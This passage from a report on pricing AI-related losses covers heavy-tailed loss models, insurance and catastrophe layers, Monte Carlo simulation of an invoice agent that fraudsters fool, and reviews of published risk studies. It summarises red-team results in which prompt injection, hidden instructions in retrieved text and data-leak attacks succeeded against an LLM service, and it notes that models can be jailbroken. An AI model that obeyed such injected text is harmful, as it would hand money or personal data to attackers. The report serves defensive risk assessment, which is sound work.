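The estimate of $45,000 per theft from the invoice company depends heavily on how likely the largest thefts are. A loss distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. The average then depends mostly on events that few analysts have seen, and in some cases it is not finite.

### The Pareto distribution

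The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss, the probability of a loss greater than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here a is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. At a = 2, doubling the amount makes a larger loss four times as rare. At a = 1, it makes a larger loss only twice as rare. The mean is

E[X] = a × m / (a − 1)

if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance is finite only if a is above 2, as Arandjelović, Shevchenko and Tzougas (2026), in *On the Approximation of Posterior Laws in Compound Loss Models*, point out.

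Suppose the smallest theft from the invoice agent is $10,000 and the company still expects 1.16 thefts a year.

| Tail index a | Median theft | Chance that a theft exceeds $1 million | Average theft | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,100 | 0.01% | $20,000 | $23,200 |
| 1.2 | $17,800 | 0.4% | $60,000 | $69,600 |
| 1.05 | $19,400 | 0.8% | $210,000 | $243,600 |
| 1 | $20,000 | 1% | No finite value | No finite value |
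| 0.7 | $26,900 | 4% | No finite value | No finite value |

The typical theft hardly changes between the first row and the third, but the expected annual loss rises more than tenfold. (The earlier average of $45,000 corresponds to a tail index of about 1.29.)

The extra loss comes from very rare thefts. At a = 1.2, thefts above $320,000 account for half of the average loss. At a = 1.05, thefts above $10.5 billion account for half. The company would suffer a theft that large about once in 1.8 million years, if it held enough money for one to be possible.

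A quantity with an infinite mean is easy to produce. Dividing $10,000 by a random number between 0 and 1 gives a result that follows the Pareto distribution with a = 1. Any finite number of draws has a finite average, but the average never settles as draws are added, because sooner or later a number very close to zero produces a result larger than all the earlier ones combined.

The world contains a finite amount of money, so no real financial loss can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit observed losses better. An analyst can always make the mean finite by cutting off the tail, but Chen and Wang warn that the result may then depend on where the analyst cuts it.

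### Fitting a tail to a few large losses

Real losses rarely follow a Pareto distribution all the way down to the smallest. Analysts therefore choose a high threshold, u, and model only the amounts by which losses exceed it. Extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues also used to forecast rare model failures, shows that for a wide range of distributions these excesses approach a single family of curves as the threshold rises. This is the generalised Pareto distribution:

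P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. When ξ is below 1, the average excess is β/(1 − ξ), which grows quickly as ξ approaches 1.

If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, few losses remain. Chen and Wang suggest, as a rough rule, using the largest 1% to 5% of losses, or 10 to 50 out of 1,000. The standard error of the estimated tail index is roughly a/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 50 losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.53, so even 1,000 recorded losses may not be enough to tell whether the average is finite. At 1.16 thefts a year, the invoice company would need more than 860 years to record that many.

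Statistical tests offer limited help in choosing the threshold. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used the lowest threshold at which a test did not reject the generalised Pareto distribution. For phishing and similar deceptions, that threshold included all 179 losses. But a test on so few losses can easily miss a poor fit, and the theory behind the distribution applies only to high thresholds.

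### Tail estimates for cyber losses

AI agents have too few recorded losses for a fit of this kind, so the closest evidence comes from cyber incidents. Chen and Wang cite published tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which imply an infinite mean. They also cite 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems.

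Malavasi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with data from Advisen, a company that collects reports of cyber incidents, mostly in the United States. They estimated a tail index below 1 for most kinds of incident and most industries. Phishing losses in the data averaged $8.9 million, about 16 times their median of $550,000.

French data support the opposite conclusion. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed 60,985 losses from complaints to the Gendarmerie, the police force for rural and suburban France. They estimated a tail exponent of 1.24, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance, and concluded that cyber losses meet a necessary condition for being insurable.

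That conclusion depends partly on the method. Dacorogna and colleagues also applied the Hill estimator, which uses the average logarithm of the ratio of each large loss to the threshold. With the same losses and threshold, it gives a tail index of about 1.04. In the invoice example, the expected annual loss would be about $60,000 with the first estimate and $300,000 with the Hill estimate.

They consider the two results compatible because their 95% interval for the Hill estimate is wide, equivalent to a tail index between 0.73 and 1.8. However, the formula they cite gives a range of only about 1.00 to 1.09 when applied to the roughly 2,100 losses above their threshold. If the narrower range is right, the difference between the two results is larger than chance would explain.

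The American and French data also cover different victims. Many of the French complaints came from individuals and small businesses, who have less to lose. Advisen relies on news reports, regulators and other public sources, which are more likely to cover large incidents. Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of its more than 132,000 events, because the rest lacked a loss amount or company details. An analyst pricing the invoice agent should probably try each source's tail index separately, since an average of 0.7 and 1.24 would describe neither group.

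Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, 2026) studied more than 150 events that each hit several insured organisations. They estimated a tail index of 0.74, which means an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Extrapolating from this, they predict an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that figure across resampled data was 621 years.

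Insurance claims don't show losses above the policy limit, so Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. Their tail index applies to money only if losses grow roughly in proportion to victims. A lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fitted the data slightly better than the Pareto, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the data are compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean.

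Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail of AI losses is getting heavier. In 2022, the best-known case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families had filed wrongful death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues also cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

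An increase in the largest loss doesn't by itself show that the tail has become heavier, because the largest loss is likely to be bigger when there are more incidents, even if the distribution hasn't changed. For a Pareto distribution with a = 1.2, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about three times as big. To show that the tail has become heavier, an analyst would have to find that large losses make up a growing share of all losses.

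### How uncertainty makes a tail heavier

An analyst's estimate of losses from attacks can have a heavy tail even when the true distribution has a light one, because the analyst doesn't know that distribution exactly.

Take an exponential distribution, in which the probability of a loss greater than y is e^(−λy). The rate λ determines how quickly large losses become rare, and the mean is 1/λ. Now suppose the analyst doesn't know λ and describes the uncertainty with another exponential distribution, whose mean is 1. Averaging over all possible rates gives

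P(Y > y) = ∫ e^(−λy) × e^(−λ) dλ = 1 / (1 + y)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The mean of Y is the area under 1/(1 + y), which is infinite. Every possible value of λ gives a finite mean, but rates close to zero give such large means that their average is infinite.

*Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (Powers and Xu, 2025) uses this distribution in an insurance example. If losses are measured in units of $10,000 and the rate is known to be 1, a loss above $1 million has a probability of about 4 in 10^44. If the rate is uncertain, the probability is about 1%. The paper describes the varying quantity as the mean loss, but the 1% figure requires the rate to vary as described above.

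Uncertainty about the tail index has a similar effect. If an analyst is 99% sure that a is 2 but allows a 1% chance that it is 1, the expected loss is infinite. Arandjelović and colleagues note that three common ways of describing uncertainty about the index all give some probability to values of 1 or below. Credibility weighting needs finite variances, so in these cases it works for the number of thefts but not for their size.

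Probabilities and medians remain finite, so the analyst can still report them. At a = 0.7, for example, the invoice company would have about a 4.5% chance each year of at least one theft above $1 million. The company can use that figure to decide whether it could survive such a theft, but not to calculate a premium for unlimited cover.

### Why pooling can make things worse

Insurance normally works by combining many independent risks, so that some customers' good years offset others' bad ones. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) describes a proof that sharing independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean instead raises the chance that each participant's loss will exceed any given amount larger than the minimum loss.

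Suppose two companies each suffer one theft and agree to split the total equally. The smallest possible theft is again $10,000. If a is 2, the agreement roughly halves each company's chance of bearing more than $1 million, from 0.01% to 0.005%. If a is 0.7, it raises the chance from 4% to 5%. Each company now bears half of both thefts instead of all of its own. The total is usually close to the larger theft, and half of a very large theft may still exceed $1 million.

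The proof assumes that losses have no upper limit. Once a contract or a technical control caps them, pooling can reduce risk again, which is one reason insurers insist on policy limits for heavy-tailed losses.

### Policy limits and permission caps

With a policy limit of M on each theft and no deductible, an insurer's average payment for Pareto losses is

m + m/(a − 1) × (1 − (m/M)^(a − 1))

for any a other than 1, and m × (1 + ln(M/m)) when a is exactly 1. Both expressions are finite even when the mean loss is not. The next table applies a limit of $1 million to the invoice example.

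| Tail index a | Average payment per theft | Insurer's expected annual payment | Expected annual loss above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $19,900 | $23,100 | $100 |
| 1.2 | $40,100 | $46,500 | $23,100 |
| 1.05 | $51,100 | $59,300 | $184,300 |
| 1 | $56,100 | $65,000 | No finite value |
| 0.7 | $109,400 | $126,900 | No finite value |

The insurer's cost now varies by a factor of about 5.5 across the table. That is still a lot of uncertainty when setting a premium, but an insurer can manage it by charging extra. Many policies also limit the total paid in a year, which protects the insurer if there are more thefts than expected.

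None of this reduces the harm. The last column shows the uninsured loss, which the company or someone else has to bear. At a = 1.05, it is about three times what the insurer pays.

Policy limits also make the tail harder to study. If a theft costs $40 million and the policy pays $1 million, the claims record may show only the $1 million. *Nelson-Aalen kernel estimator to the tail index of right censored Pareto-type data* (2025) treats such a loss as censored, meaning it is known only to be at least as large as the limit. Counting the payment as the full loss would make the tail look lighter than it is.

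A permission cap limits the loss itself. Suppose the payment system stops any theft at $100,000 and the AI model cannot override this cap. If thieves who would have taken more now take exactly that amount, the formula for the policy limit still applies, with the cap in place of M. The expected annual loss is then about $22,000 at a = 2, $33,000 at a = 1.2 and $50,000 at a = 0.7. Without the cap, it ranges from $23,200 to infinity.

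The cap therefore reduces both the loss and the importance of knowing the tail index. The company could learn more about its future losses by setting the cap than by collecting data on large thefts for years. However, somebody has to approve legitimate payments above the cap.

The cap has to apply to the whole theft, not just to each payment. If the agent can release 50 payments before anyone checks them, a cap of $100,000 per payment still allows a theft of $5 million. A cap on payments also doesn't limit other kinds of harm, such as a leak of suppliers' bank details.

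### Weitzman's argument about unbounded catastrophe

Permission caps help much less when a system's output is information. If a chatbot helps somebody cause mass deaths, no setting limits the number of victims. The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same problem in climate policy, where nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts from uncertainty about the parameters that determine the damage. Data reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, and averaging over what remains makes the tail heavier, as in the exponential example. Existing knowledge can't narrowly bound the total damage, so the tail includes outcomes that would destroy most of what people have. Risk aversion adds to the problem, because each further loss matters more to people who have less left.

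The result is known as the Dismal Theorem. According to Nordhaus (2010), it holds that under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion, society's expected loss from unlikely catastrophes is indefinitely large, and standard cost-benefit analysis can't be applied. Taken literally, that would justify spending almost everything on a safeguard that made the catastrophe slightly less likely.

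People don't follow the theorem in practice, even when their own lives are at stake. *Risk-Based Care*, an article about intensive care, notes that the same reasoning would require infinite spending to prevent a patient's death. Hospitals spend a great deal on critical care, but not without limit. This doesn't show which of the theorem's assumptions is wrong.

Real losses have a ceiling. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) points out that a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the infinite mean suggested by historical death tolls is only apparent. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) proposes a way to calculate the true mean in such cases. The method uses a logarithmic transformation to stretch the bounded range into an unbounded one, fits the tail there, and then reverses the transformation. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean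 Pareto models* (2024) mentions the simpler methods of cutting off the distribution at some level or attaching a lighter tail far out.

All these methods give a finite mean, but that mean can depend heavily on the chosen ceiling. For example, suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $10,000 and a = 0.7, and any loss above the ceiling is counted as equal to it. A ceiling of $1 billion gives an average loss of about $1 million, while a ceiling of $1 trillion gives about $8.35 million. At a = 2, the average would be about $20,000 with either ceiling.

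The reply therefore refutes the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but Weitzman's practical worry largely remains. If the tail is heavy enough, a cost-benefit analysis will mostly reflect a guess about the worst possible case. Weitzman (2011) also said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

Murray and colleagues propose limiting the probability that losses exceed a stated amount. For a regulator, this avoids part of the problem, because the chance of more than $1 billion in damage doesn't depend on whether the ceiling is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. But such a limit treats a loss just above $1 billion the same as one a thousand times larger, so a regulator would need several limits at different amounts.

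### Who could pay for an AI catastrophe

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They propose dividing the largest losses into layers, each funded by a different source.

One source could be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created an institute to inspect their plants and share data on incidents. A mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited supported the institute by charging safer operators less. Serious incidents later declined sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the decline to this arrangement, although regulators also tightened their rules after the accident.

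A mutual of leading AI developers could likewise inspect its members, who would each have a financial reason to care about the others' mistakes. But it would have few members, and a single disaster could cost more than all of them had paid in. If the tail of the loss distribution were heavy enough to make the mean loss infinite, sharing losses without a limit could also leave each member worse off. A mutual would therefore need a cap on what it pays and someone else to cover losses above that cap.

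Investors in a catastrophe bond put money in a trust and receive a high rate of interest for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe occurs, they lose some or all of that money, which helps pay the claims. Because the trust already holds the money, the insurer doesn't have to worry that the investors won't pay.

The bonds are expensive for the same reason, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some economists hope that bond prices would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because AI developers know much more about their systems than investors do, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before issuing a bond.

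The government would probably cover the last layer, as it does for American nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If an AI disaster cost $30 billion and the same layers applied, insurers would pay $0.5 billion, AI developers $13 billion and taxpayers $16.5 billion.

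Terrorism insurance shows what can happen when nobody arranges such a layer in advance. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American policies covered terrorism without pricing it properly. Afterwards insurers excluded it, and because lenders required the cover, construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues put the total cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, with only $56 billion from the direct loss of life and property. An estimate of direct damage alone could similarly miss most of the cost of an AI catastrophe.

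The United States then created a federal backstop for terrorism risk, and private insurers returned to the market. Trout and colleagues call the backstop a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government a modest profit. Trout and colleagues suggest that a state backing AI insurance should demand something in return, such as premiums or security requirements.

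Those premiums would be hard to set because the government would be covering the part of the distribution with the least data. It could still reduce the potential loss by requiring controls that limit what an AI system can do. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that no institution could insure against human extinction, the most extreme outcome that some experts fear.

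## Combining the parts into a loss distribution

The invoice company's estimates of 1.16 thefts a year and $45,000 per theft give an expected annual loss of about $52,000, but not a loss exceedance curve. That curve is difficult to calculate with a formula because the number of thefts, their sizes and the inputs behind both are uncertain. Analysts therefore usually simulate many possible years, a technique called the Monte Carlo method.

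### Simulating a year

To simulate one year, an analyst takes four steps:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain input: the campaigns per year, the chance that a campaign fools the agent, the share of fraudulent payments that get past the later controls, and whatever determines the sizes of thefts.
2. Multiply the first three inputs to get the average number of thefts, then draw the actual number from a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that arrive at a steady average rate.
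3. Draw a size for each theft.
4. Add up the sizes to get the year's loss.

The analyst repeats these steps thousands of times. The mean of the totals is the expected annual loss, and the share of totals above a given amount is the height of the exceedance curve at that amount. For example, if 280 of 10,000 simulated years have losses above $1 million, the curve's height at $1 million is 2.8%.

The invoice agent's inputs in the next table are again invented. An ordinary theft costs $20,000 and a large one $520,000, so the middle values reproduce the average of $45,000. A real simulation would draw loss sizes from a continuous curve, but using only two lets a reader check the results by hand.

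| Input | Low value (25% likely) | Middle value (50%) | High value (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that a campaign fools the agent | 20.5% | 29% | 41% |
| Share of fraudulent payments that get past the controls | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of thefts that are large | 1% | 5% | 20% |

The range for fooling the agent roughly matches the sampling error of a red team test with 50 goals. The other three ranges are wider because the company has less evidence for them.

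### Drawing the inputs once a year

The analyst should draw each uncertain input once per simulated year and use that value throughout the year. Suppose a company suffers ten thefts a year and doesn't know whether a typical theft costs $20,000 or $70,000. With one draw per year, half of the simulated years cost $200,000 and the other half $700,000. If the analyst draws again for each theft, high and low draws mostly cancel out, and about nine years in ten cost between $350,000 and $550,000. The simulation then understates the chance of a $700,000 year, which is the outcome the company should worry about.

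The table below shows the results for the invoice agent under three approaches, as the number of simulated years becomes very large.

| Result | Every input at its middle value | Inputs drawn once a year | Inputs redrawn for every event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $52,000 | $123,000 | $123,000 |
| Chance of a year without a loss | 31% | 35% | 12% |
| Chance of losing more than $500,000 | 5.6% | 12% | 15% |
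| Chance of losing more than $1 million | 0.16% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Chance of losing more than $1.5 million | 0.003% | 0.9% | 0.06% |

Allowing for uncertainty more than doubles the expected annual loss, because high input values raise it more than low ones reduce it. The average number of campaigns, for instance, is 31 rather than 20. Redrawing the inputs for every event gives the right expected loss but understates the chance of a loss above $1.5 million by a factor of about 13. It also understates the chance of a loss-free year.

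To simulate several consecutive years, the analyst should use the same draw in every year for anything that is unknown but constant, such as how well the bank's fraud screening works. Only inputs that change over time need a new draw each year.

The number of simulated years also limits the precision. With 10,000 years, the estimate of the expected annual loss would have a 95% margin of error of about $5,600, and losses would exceed $1.5 million in only about 86 of those years. Simulating more years reduces this error with little extra compute, but it doesn't make the inputs more certain.

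### What drives the spread

About 56% of the variance in the company's yearly losses comes from luck and would remain even if the company knew every input exactly. The rest comes from uncertainty about the inputs, which makes the expected annual loss uncertain too.

| Input | Expected annual loss at the input's low and high values, with the others in the middle | Variance in expected annual loss that learning this input alone would remove |
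|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | $13,000 to $209,000 | 36% |
| Share of thefts that are large | $29,000 to $139,000 | 16% |
| Share that get past the controls | $26,000 to $104,000 | 10% |
| Chance that a campaign fools the agent | $37,000 to $74,000 | 3% |

The percentages don't add up to 100% because the inputs are multiplied together, so some of the variance comes from combinations of inputs, such as many campaigns in a year when large thefts are common.

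The number of campaigns contributes most to the uncertainty in the loss estimate, and the red team's result contributes least. But the range for that result covers only sampling error, not the possibility that real fraudsters use methods the team didn't try.

In the worst years, the share of large thefts matters about as much as the number of campaigns. Of the simulated years with losses above $1 million, about 80% have an input of 80 campaigns a year and about 80% have a large-theft share of 20%, although each value occurs in only a quarter of all simulated years.

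The simulation covers only uncertainty about the values of the inputs, which Bates calls parameter uncertainty in *Dissolving AI Risk*. It can't account for a mistake in the model's structure. For example, it draws the inputs independently, but there may be more campaigns when the agent is easier to fool. If those two inputs are always low, middle or high together, the expected annual loss rises from $123,000 to $150,000, even though the range of each input stays the same.

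### A published conversion from attacks to dollars

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, converted automated attack results directly into monetary terms. They built a question-answering service that could search 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, then attacked it with Garak, a tool that sends large numbers of hostile prompts.

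The analysis used Laplace's rule to turn the number of successful attacks in each category into a probability. It modeled the size of the loss with triangular distributions, which need only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For leaks of personal data, these values were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. Each of 10,000 simulation runs sampled whether an attack succeeded and, if it did, drew a loss.

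| Attack category | Successes without a control | Expected loss without a control | Expected loss with access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking personal data | 50 of 50 | $181,223 | $3,157 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 160 of 160 | $73,310 | $8,856 |
| Prompt injection | 500 of 500 | $53,718 | $94 |
| Making the model repeat the attacker's text | 138 of 180 | $2,863 | $3,021 |
| Prompts written by another model | 1 of 25 | $2,598 | $3,838 |
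| Total | 849 of 915 | $313,712 | $18,966 |

Access control, which limits the documents a user's request can reach, cut the total by 94%. Software that removed names and other identifying details from retrieved documents cut it by 57%. An output filter, NeMo Guardrails, made almost no difference.

The expected losses are easy to check without the simulation, which is needed only for the exceedance curves. The mean of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three. For leaks of personal data, the mean is $185,000 and Laplace's rule gives a success probability of 51/52, so the expected loss is about $181,400.

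The $313,712 is the expected loss from exactly one attack of each kind, not an annual loss, but Moulton and colleagues compare it with a yearly cost. They divide the reduction in expected loss by an assumed $30,000 a year for access control and report a return of $9.83 for every dollar spent. The return would be about 98 cents if the service faced one such round of attacks every ten years, and about $98 if it faced ten rounds a year. The 94% reduction is more robust because it doesn't depend on the overall attack rate, provided the five kinds of attack are equally common.

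The comparison uses an assumed cost of $30,000 for each of the three controls so that it reflects only differences in effectiveness. A company choosing between the controls would have to replace that figure with real prices, which could change the ranking.

The triangular distributions also cap the cost of any leak at $500,000, about a tenth of the average that IBM reports for a data breach. The owner therefore can't use the resulting curves to judge whether the business would survive a severe leak, although the paper describes them as heavy-tailed.

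Some of the smaller differences are due to chance. The simulated expected loss was $1,456 lower with NeMo Guardrails, but attacks succeeded at least as often with the filter as without it in all five categories, so the reduction must be simulation noise. Part of the loss that remains under access control depends on how many attacks were tried, because Laplace's rule gives a probability above zero even when none succeed. That probability is about 1.9% for data leakage, with no successes in 50 attempts, and 0.2% for prompt injection, with none in 500.

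The strongest result needs the most caution, because Moulton and colleagues simulated access control by making the personal data unreachable, so attacks on those data were bound to fail. A real system has to let authorised users in, and criminals can steal their passwords. It is also unclear why hiding the records stopped all 500 prompt injections when removing personal details from the records stopped none.

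The service ran on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its near-total failure without controls shouldn't be applied to a stronger model. The simulation is also limited because it treats each Laplace estimate as exact instead of sampling the success rate from a distribution.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, starts from the attackers rather than from a test. In its methodology, Murray and colleagues recommend breaking a risk into steps that specialists can estimate separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculate

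annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, 10 criminal groups working without AI each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total loss is about $102 million a year.

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack, such as getting into the network or moving between machines. Each probability assumes success at the previous stage. Multiplying them can compound small errors. If specialists overestimated nine such probabilities by a tenth each, the product would be about 2.4 times the correct value.

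Murray and colleagues guard against this by comparing the model's results with outside figures. The model implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments when extended to all the criminals they think carry out such attacks, which is close to a published estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments worldwide in 2024.

The estimate of how AI changes the risk uses scores on two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Specialists estimate each input assuming that attackers have an AI system that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The scores measure what a model can do for an attacker, unlike red team results, which measure how well a deployed system resists attack.

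The risk models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues left out a factor for safeguards because even leading AI models could be jailbroken. They suggest adding one as safeguards improve, and red team results could help estimate it.

### Asking specialists

The estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which participants make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each question, participants gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lay within that range.

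A single scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each person. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, so the nine specialists covered only the ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

To combine the experts' answers, the simulation picks one expert at random for each run and takes every input from that person. This serves the same purpose as drawing the invoice agent's inputs once a year. If the simulation mixed one expert's number of attackers with another's probability of success, optimistic and pessimistic estimates would partly cancel out, and the result would look too certain.

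The models estimate that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The largest proportional increase was for phishing. Part of the decrease comes from the method, because the simulated experts sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario.

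The human specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their distribution for total harm was so skewed that its mean was higher than at least three quarters of the estimates. One participant apparently overlooked the figure supplied for a factor's value without AI, and estimated that its value with AI would be a third of that.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average. However, their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and their estimate of the increase in total harm from AI could be more than ten times smaller. Close agreement on the probabilities therefore doesn't imply close agreement on the total. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because they were five versions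 of one model and so weren't independent.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think comparisons between risks can be useful. They haven't tested the models' predictions against later incidents.

The output also differs from a loss exceedance curve, because it describes uncertainty about the expected annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. For the invoice agent, the expected annual loss is above $500,000 in 4.7% of the draws, but the actual loss exceeds $500,000 in 12% of years. An insurer that mistook 4.7% for the chance of losing more than $500,000 in a given year would hold too little money.

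Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses may need a separate model, because people struggle to account for them when estimating an average. Some attacks have no comparable past event on which to base an estimate. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a 2026 report on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would need to be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

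### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned the whole approach in a discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. He expects better estimates from describing an AI model to specialists in detail and asking them directly how much damage it will do in a year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts directly about 24 AI risks, and they judged each more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes.

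Roger's main objection is that multiplying separate estimates leaves out feedback. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may intervene. AI could also help defenders find flaws in their own software, or enable new kinds of attack that the chosen scenarios don't include. Specialists who estimate the total loss directly can account for these effects, any of which could change the result more than a better estimate of one attack stage.

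Jakub Krys, replying for SaferAI, said that specialists had found narrow questions easier to reason about and that their answers were easier to combine. He cited three studies, from 1988 to 1996, in which estimating the parts gave better results than estimating the whole. But he conceded that the studies might not apply to models like SaferAI's, and that the gain could be lost when the parts are combined.

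Roger thought it was a bad idea to prefer narrow questions just because specialists agree on them more easily. If specialists agree about the parts but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. By applying their own formula, the organisers settle that disagreement without revealing it, and most of the specialists might reject the formula if asked.

Krys answered that people who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks. Narrow questions give everyone the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the estimates. He also accepted, in favour of direct questions, that averaging over people's different scenarios might be a good way to cover the possibilities.

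SaferAI's strongest argument is that a model made of parts is more useful because it shows where the risk comes from. A company can see which stage of an attack to block, and a critic can challenge a specific number. A single figure for annual damage doesn't allow either. Roger agreed that experts should explain their forecasts, perhaps with explicit models of their own, because this makes the forecasts easier to audit, but he objected to letting a fixed formula determine the final number.

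The formula could in principle include the feedback. Krys mentioned copulas, functions that link the distributions of several uncertain quantities, but each link needs more estimates from the same specialists. He agreed that the lack of feedback was probably the models' biggest drawback, though he doubted that direct questions would handle feedback better. SaferAI would like to check the detailed models against direct estimates of the total, but has lacked the time and money.

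On the evidence so far, Roger's approach seems better for estimating the total loss, and SaferAI's for comparing safeguards. The company could ask a few fraud investigators to estimate the invoice agent's yearly loss before showing them the model. If they estimated $1 million and the simulation produced $123,000, the company would have good reason to look for a kind of theft missing from the model. It would still need the separate estimate for the controls to decide whether a second phone call is worth its cost.

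### The precedent of the 1975 reactor study

SaferAI takes encouragement from the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which estimated the risk of nuclear accidents in the United States. When the physicist Norman Rasmussen began planning it in 1972, no large reactor had suffered the kind of accident it was meant to assess. A reactor also has thousands of safety components (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and calculated the probability of each combination.

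The results, published in 1975, were reassuring. The accompanying press release gave a person living near a nuclear plant a one in five billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the summary presented such figures with more confidence than the limited data justified.

The commission asked a group led by another physicist, Harold Lewis, to review the study. The group praised the method but couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the error ranges were greatly understated, partly because data were often inadequate and partly because the study couldn't quantify multiple failures that shared a cause. A separate *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk.

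In a January 1979 policy statement, the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it didn't regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it allowed its staff to use parts of the study where the data were good enough, and it supported wider use of the method.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important contributors to meltdown risk, and both played a part in the accident. Official inquiries then called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important for licensing and deciding what to inspect.

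This history supports SaferAI's view that a model can help find weaknesses before anyone can trust its total, but it doesn't show that the total will eventually become reliable for AI. Roger argued that nuclear safety can rely on modelling much more than cybersecurity can. Fraudsters who find a weakness in the invoice agent also have a strong incentive to use it again, and no such incentive makes a reactor's valves fail more often.

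## Attackers who choose their targets and methods

The timing and size of a flood don't depend on a levee's weaknesses, so engineers can estimate how often a river will reach each height, work out which floods will get past the levee, and multiply their frequency by the damage they would do. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces this method to nineteenth-century flood forecasts for the Thames, and rates the US government's models of natural hazards as close to the state of the art. A new levee doesn't change how often it rains, though it may increase the potential damage by encouraging people to build on the flood plain.

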